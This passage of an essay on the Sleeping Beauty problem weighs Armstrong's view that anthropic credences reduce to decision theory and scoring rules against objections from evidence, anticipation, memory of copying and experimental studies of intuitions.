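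That inference treats each stake as an isolated bet, as a causal decision theorist would. An evidential halfer also stakes 1/3, because she gives heads and tails equal credence but counts two bets if the coin lands tails. The other two pairings give different answers, as they did for the coupon. A causal halfer stakes nothing, so her wealth never grows. An evidential thirder stakes 3/5, as if tails had a probability of 4/5, and her wealth grows by only about 1.2% per experiment.

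The growth-maximizing stake agrees with the thirder's report because maximizing growth is equivalent to minimizing the summed logarithmic penalty. Let *r* = (1 − *b*)/2, so that 1 − *b* = 2*r* and 1 + *b* = 2(1 − *r*). Beauty's wealth is a product, so its logarithm is a sum with one term for each bet. Each term is a constant minus the logarithmic penalty for reporting *r* as the probability of heads. Minimizing the summed penalty gives *r* = 1/3. Beauty has a reason to sum the penalties here because the two bets she makes if the coin lands tails each multiply her wealth.

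Abramowitz also shows that a thirder who accepts only bets that would make her wealth grow is safe from Dutch books, while a halfer is not. Suppose a bet on Sunday multiplies her wealth by 0.66 on heads and 2 on tails, and a bet at each awakening multiplies it by 1.5 on heads and 0.67 on tails. A halfer who looks at one bet at a time accepts both, because 0.66 × 2 and 1.5 × 0.67 are each more than 1. If she starts with $100, she ends with $99 on heads and about $90 on tails. An evidential halfer would turn down the waking bet, because it applies twice on tails and 1.5 × 0.67² is only about 0.67.

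## Whether the number obtained is a probability

Beauty's best report of heads is 1/3 if she sums her penalties and 1/2 if she averages them. Whether either number deserves to be called her credence depends on what we think a scoring rule can do. There are three claims one could make for it:

- A score can elicit a credence. Beauty already has one, and the penalty gives her a reason to reveal it.
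- A score can define a credence. We agree to use the word for whichever report has the smallest expected penalty.
- There is no credence beyond the best report. Once Beauty knows what to report, given her aims, no question remains about what to believe.

Armstrong has defended the last and strongest claim. Objections that appeal to evidence, anticipated experience or remembered frequencies all apply to this claim but not to the other two.

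### Eliciting a credence and defining one

Suppose Beauty wakes with a definite credence in heads and wants to minimize her total Brier penalty. If she is a causal decision theorist, she reports her credence honestly. An evidential decision theorist counts the tails penalty twice, so she reports 1/3 if her credence is 1/2, and 1/5 if it is 1/3. As with the coupon prices, a report of 1/3 could come from a causal thirder or an evidential halfer. An experimenter can therefore infer Beauty's credence from her report only after finding out which decision theory she follows.

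The claim that a score defines a credence faces a different objection. We trust strictly proper scores because they lead forecasters to report credences they already have, in cases where everyone agrees that they have them. Beauty's credence is in dispute, so we cannot check whether the score gets it right. Using the score to define her credence extends it beyond the cases that justified it. (Norton's complaint about circularity was that the choice of score already favours probabilities. This complaint would remain even if Norton were wrong.)

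Extending a definition is not arbitrary when only one extension preserves a rule we want to keep. For example, mathematicians define 2 to the power of 1/2 as √2 because it is the only positive number that preserves the rule for adding exponents. The equivalent requirement for scores is that the extended definition must return the ordinary credence when nobody is duplicated. Summing, averaging and the Euclidean norm (which gave Beauty a report of 0.414) all meet this requirement, so it is no reason to call any one of the resulting quantities the probability.

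### Armstrong's case for stopping at decisions

Armstrong holds that the world probabilities, Beauty's preferences and a decision theory for identical agents determine every choice she has to make. Two Beauties who agree on all of these will buy the same coupons, even if one says the probability of heads is 1/2 and the other says 1/3. In *Anthropics and Fermi*, Armstrong concluded that there is no well-defined probability of intelligent life in the universe, only better and worse estimates under a chosen way of combining scores.

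According to the argument, none of the usual reasons for believing in probabilities picks out one answer. Long-run frequencies and calibration both depend on whether one counts experiments or awakenings. Quanta Magazine (2016) describes these two ways of counting as points of view, with halfers counting as the experimenter would and thirders as the subject would.

Armstrong adds that the answer depends on which question Beauty asks first. She reaches 1/2 if she first asks which world she is in, and 1/3 if she first asks which awakening is hers. Ordinary language does not help her choose, because "I expect to see this" and "I expect someone exactly like me to see this" mean the same thing until there are duplicates.

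Dutch book arguments are supposed to show that an agent must have probabilities at all, and Cox's theorem derives the same requirement from conditions on consistent reasoning. But both allow different starting probabilities. For Beauty, the result of a Dutch book also depends on her decision theory and on how much her awakenings care about one another. Armstrong treats this as one of the best reasons to think that probability is the wrong tool here. On this view, the arguments that obliged us to have a credence no longer apply, which is a stronger claim than that betting odds can differ from beliefs, as they did for the ice-cream seller with a stake in the weather.

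Three familiar arguments fail to single out an answer, but another might succeed, so their failure doesn't show that there is nothing further to know. To show that, Armstrong needs the premise that a credence is nothing more than its role in making choices and scoring predictions, which opponents reject.

Armstrong later softened the claim. *Anthropic probabilities answering different questions* argues that there are answers, one for each way of asking the question. Suppose a small universe with one copy of you and a large universe with nine are equally likely, and each copy watches its own series of random bits. If this happens many times, how often is the universe large?

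| What you count | Share that is large |
|---|---|
| Copies of you | 9/10 |
| Universes that contain a copy of you | 1/2 |
| Universes that contain someone with exactly your memories | 1/2 before the first bit, 0.67 after one, 0.85 after three, and close to 9/10 after many |

All these figures are correct. The last one drifts for the same reason that Beauty's ten coin tosses changed her credence under the Halfer Rule. An agent then uses decision theory to select the question that matters for her choice. Someone who cares about total welfare needs to know where most of the copies are, and someone who cares about average welfare needs to know which universe is more likely. On this view, "the probability of heads" is ambiguous rather than meaningless, and halfers and thirders are right about different things.

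### A conflict between Sunday, Monday and Tuesday

Armstrong has another argument that does not depend on frequencies. In *Anthropic reasoning with duplication is not consistent*, the researchers toss a coin while Beauty sleeps. On heads, she wakes alone in room 1 on Monday. On tails, they duplicate her and one Beauty wakes in each of two identical rooms. On Tuesday, each Beauty learns her room number. Nobody loses any memories. *Simplifying the anthropic impossibility result* reduces the argument to a few steps:

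1. On Sunday there is one Beauty, and her credence in heads is 1/2.
2. On Tuesday no two Beauties in the same world have the same evidence. Armstrong thinks each should therefore ask only whether someone with her evidence exists in a given world. A Beauty in room 1 exists either way, so her credence in heads is 1/2. A Beauty in room 2 knows that the coin landed tails.
3. On Monday, let *w* be Beauty's credence that she is in room 1. Her credence in heads must be the average of the two Tuesday credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each room is. This is *w* × 1/2 + (1 − *w*) × 0 = *w*/2.
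4. On Sunday she was certain that she would wake, so waking should leave her credence at 1/2. But *w*/2 equals 1/2 only if *w* is 1, which would make her certain that she is not in room 2.

Every view has to reject one of these steps.

| View | Heads on Sunday | Heads on Monday | Heads on Tuesday, in room 1 | Step rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 4 |
| SSA | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2 |
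| Double-halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| SIA applied to whole life histories | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

The last view looks the strangest, because it gives a fair coin a 1/3 chance of heads before anyone has tossed it.

Some readers of the posts thought the second step was the mistake. They argued that Beauty is sure to be in room 1 on heads but has only an even chance of being there on tails, so learning that she is in room 1 should raise her credence in heads to 2/3 by ordinary conditionalization. Another reader asked why Beauty should not foresee a change in her own credence, citing the example of Roulette Rory, who will die with a probability of 75% if a coin lands heads. Rory's credence in tails is 1/2 today, but if she survives it should be 0.5/(0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8. Armstrong replied that Rory also has a possible future in which she is dead and observes nothing. This future has a probability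 of 3/8 and occurs only on heads, so it exactly balances the rise in her credence in tails if she survives. Beauty wakes in all her futures, so she has no such future to balance a change in her credence.

The result shows that no account of Beauty's credence can keep every familiar rule. This doesn't rule out a correct account, and Armstrong considers SIA the best candidate because it breaks the rules only at the moment of duplication. Armstrong still regards decision theory as more fundamental, with probability as the special case in which the agent's utility is a strictly proper score.

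Suppose Beauty follows SIA and arranges for a billion copies of herself if the coin, which has already landed, shows tails. She will wake almost certain of tails, so her choice about copying today changes her opinion tomorrow about a past event, in a direction she can predict. Treating her number as only the report that minimizes a total penalty is attractive because it makes this change unsurprising, since an error on tails would now count a billion times.

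### Belief as an answer to evidence

Opponents say that this reverses the proper order, because we believe things on the basis of our evidence and need those beliefs before we can work out what to do. DiGiovanni objects on these grounds that a credence about a coin toss should not depend on how much we care about our duplicates.

Armstrong's *Anthropic reasoning without duplicates is just standard* discusses the sailor's child, a puzzle that can be solved from evidence alone, without considering anyone's preferences. A sailor visits Amsterdam and Boston and tosses a coin. On heads he has a child in one of the two cities, chosen at random, and on tails he has a child in each. You search Amsterdam and find a child. The search was certain to succeed on tails and had an even chance on heads, so your credence in tails should be 2/3. Suppose instead that a friend searches both cities and introduces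 you to one of the sailor's children, choosing at random if there are two, and the child is from Amsterdam. You were certain to meet a child, and that child was equally likely to come from either city whether the coin landed heads or tails, so your credence in tails stays at 1/2. The two answers differ only because you got the evidence in different ways.

Armstrong accepts this kind of reasoning for people without duplicates. In the same post, he sets aside arguments from accuracy and betting, because one could always say that "they force behaviour, not beliefs", and compares pieces of evidence instead. If you have walked through a wood by one of two roads and then hear that one of them was booby-trapped, you conclude that it was the other one. You would reason the same way if you heard that one road was blocked or painted pink, so the fact that you could have died has no special effect on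 your beliefs.

When the child asks about the coin, it is unclear whether finding that you exist is like a successful search or like meeting a child someone has picked out for you. One reader answered that it is like a search, because the child is twice as likely to be born on tails, but that the answer changes for a person who would have existed either way and has merely split in two. Someone who starts from evidence must therefore still say how likely it was that *I* would have this evidence, and halfers and thirders disagree about this. Even people who agree on what the evidence supports may still disagree about what to believe. Schwarz thinks that it supports heads to degree 1/3 but that Beauty should believe heads to degree 1/2.

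That is an obstacle, but the disagreement is still about what the evidence supports, not about preferences. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) argues that Kolmogorov's axioms, the standard axioms of probability, can describe the problem adequately, so we can assess both views in precise mathematical terms. If so, Armstrong is wrong to call probability the wrong tool. But the axioms alone don't determine which view is right, because credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 in the three awakenings satisfy them as well as 1/3 in each.

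### What will I see?

Armstrong reports in *Anthropics and Fermi* that audiences often find the decision theory interesting but want to know what we should really expect to see when we point a telescope at the stars. Replying that "really expect to see" is incoherent does not satisfy them.

A reader of that post illustrated the complaint with someone who spends a day betting on an ordinary coin as if heads had a probability of 99%. This person will lose money but still see heads about half the time. The reader argued that the odds used for decisions therefore differ from the odds observed, and that Armstrong had shown only that the first kind fails for duplicates. Armstrong replied that the example describes a bad prior, which would give bad results in both probability theory and decision theory. An agent who started with some credence in each possible bias would soon bet at even odds under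 either theory.

The reader then said that people ultimately care about which experiences occur and in what proportions, and asked what a decision aims at if the proportions themselves come out of that decision. Armstrong responded by asking whether two exact duplicates having the same experience count as two experiences, one, or something in between. This makes choosing between summing and averaging a matter of values, but provides no way to make that choice.

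An earlier proposal, *Subjective anticipation as a decision process*, replaces the question of whether you will "be" a certain future copy with the question of how many chocolate bars that copy would have to receive for you to give one up now. Armstrong would give up a bar now so that the survivor of two identical copies could have two later, but would not do it for a stranger. Armstrong admits that generosity can produce the same trades as anticipation. Parents, for example, make sacrifices for a child without expecting to become the child.

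The denial is more convincing on Sunday than on Monday. Suppose Beauty knows on Sunday that the coin has landed tails and that she will wake in both rooms. She then knows everything that will happen, and it is hard to say what fact she is missing when she wonders which room she will see. But once she has woken and has not yet looked at the door, she does not know which room she is in, and she can find out by looking. A critic can reasonably say that there should be a rational degree of belief wherever there is ordinary ignorance like this.

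### Learning from memories of being copied

The same reader said that if they remembered many duplications, and the frequencies matched SIA to the tenth decimal place, they would start valuing their copies according to SIA. Another comment compares this to gravity, which we also accept only because of what we and people like us remember.

*UDT can learn anthropic probabilities* turns the idea into a game. Suppose there is a 1 in 11 chance that tomorrow a machine will turn you into 100 people. SSA gives odds of 10 to 1 against being one of the copies, and SIA gives odds of 10 to 1 in favour. Everyone keeps their memories and plays again. If you start out undecided between the two rules and remember being copied in five rounds out of eight, your memories favour SIA by 10⁵ to 10³, or 100 to 1, and you should bet on copying next time. The post shows that an updateless agent will bet this way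 if it values each copy by the average of the weights that SSA and SIA give it. People with many copyings in their past have descendants with large SIA weights and tiny SSA weights, so their choices matter mostly under the SIA weights.

How common copying is depends on whether you count plays or people. Of 11 typical plays of a single round, ten leave one person uncopied and one produces 100 copies. Copying therefore happens in only one play out of 11, but 100 of the 110 people at the end remember it. Whichever rule you prefer, both counts are correct and the people with each set of memories exist. Remembering five copyings therefore favours SIA only if you already think of yourself as drawn at random by one rule or the other. The post concedes that "from an agnostic perspective we can't tell what's being learned".

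Wei Dai made the same point in the discussion of anticipation. In each round, experimenters make two extra copies of a person, label the three A, B and C, and ask each to guess whether their label is A. They reward correct guesses with cake, which they give to further copies so that repetition doesn't make it less enjoyable. Then they delete everyone except A, who starts the next round. The survivor remembers being A every time, but guessing "not A" is still better, because two copies then get cake in each round instead of one. A critic called it cheating to change a frequency by killing observers, and proposed counting everyone who ever learned a label, which makes the frequency of A 1/3. That rule is sensible, but it requires deciding whom to count before looking at any memories.

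This reply threatens to rule out learning about ordinary coins from memory too. If the universe is large enough, someone has seen a fair coin land heads a thousand times in a row, yet we still learn about coins from what we remember. We can because such people are rare enough to ignore on every plausible way of counting. For duplicates, which memories are rare enough to ignore depends on how we count. The appeal to memory therefore doesn't refute Armstrong. But the reply leaves open whether there is a fact to learn, and shows only that we can't learn it from memories without a prior view about whose memories are typical.

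### How people answer the question

Philosophers on both sides appeal to what seems obvious about Beauty. Colombo, Lai and Crupi (2018), in *Sleeping Beauty goes to the lab*, tested whether untrained people reason like halfers or thirders. Halfers hold that self-locating information is irrelevant to the coin in Beauty's case, while thirders treat it as evidence like any other. The researchers wrote several versions of the story with different kinds of information and collected judgments on a seven-point scale.

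The answers fitted neither pattern. People tended to treat self-locating information as relevant but gave it much less weight than a thirder would. The researchers suggest that self-locating information may make people more cautious than familiar statistical evidence does. In a 2015 draft, Colombo and colleagues described the discount as systematic and said that any psychologically adequate analysis must allow for it. They did not assume that the steps on the scale were equal, so their result gives the direction of the discount but not a typical credence such as 0.4.

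So neither camp can claim that its answer is what everyone thinks before studying philosophy. The finding is also consistent with Armstrong's remark that human intuitions evolved without duplication, merging or amnesia drugs, and so may be a poor guide to them. But it cannot tell us what Beauty should believe. People might discount self-locating evidence because it deserves less weight, because they are unsure how to use it, or because some of them are thinking about experiments and others about awakenings. *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness* frames the philosophical question as how rational subjects ought to deal with such cases, not how Beauty's mind works. A survey also cannot show whether there is a fact about her credence beyond her best report, since people who had never thought about scoring rules would give the same answers either way.
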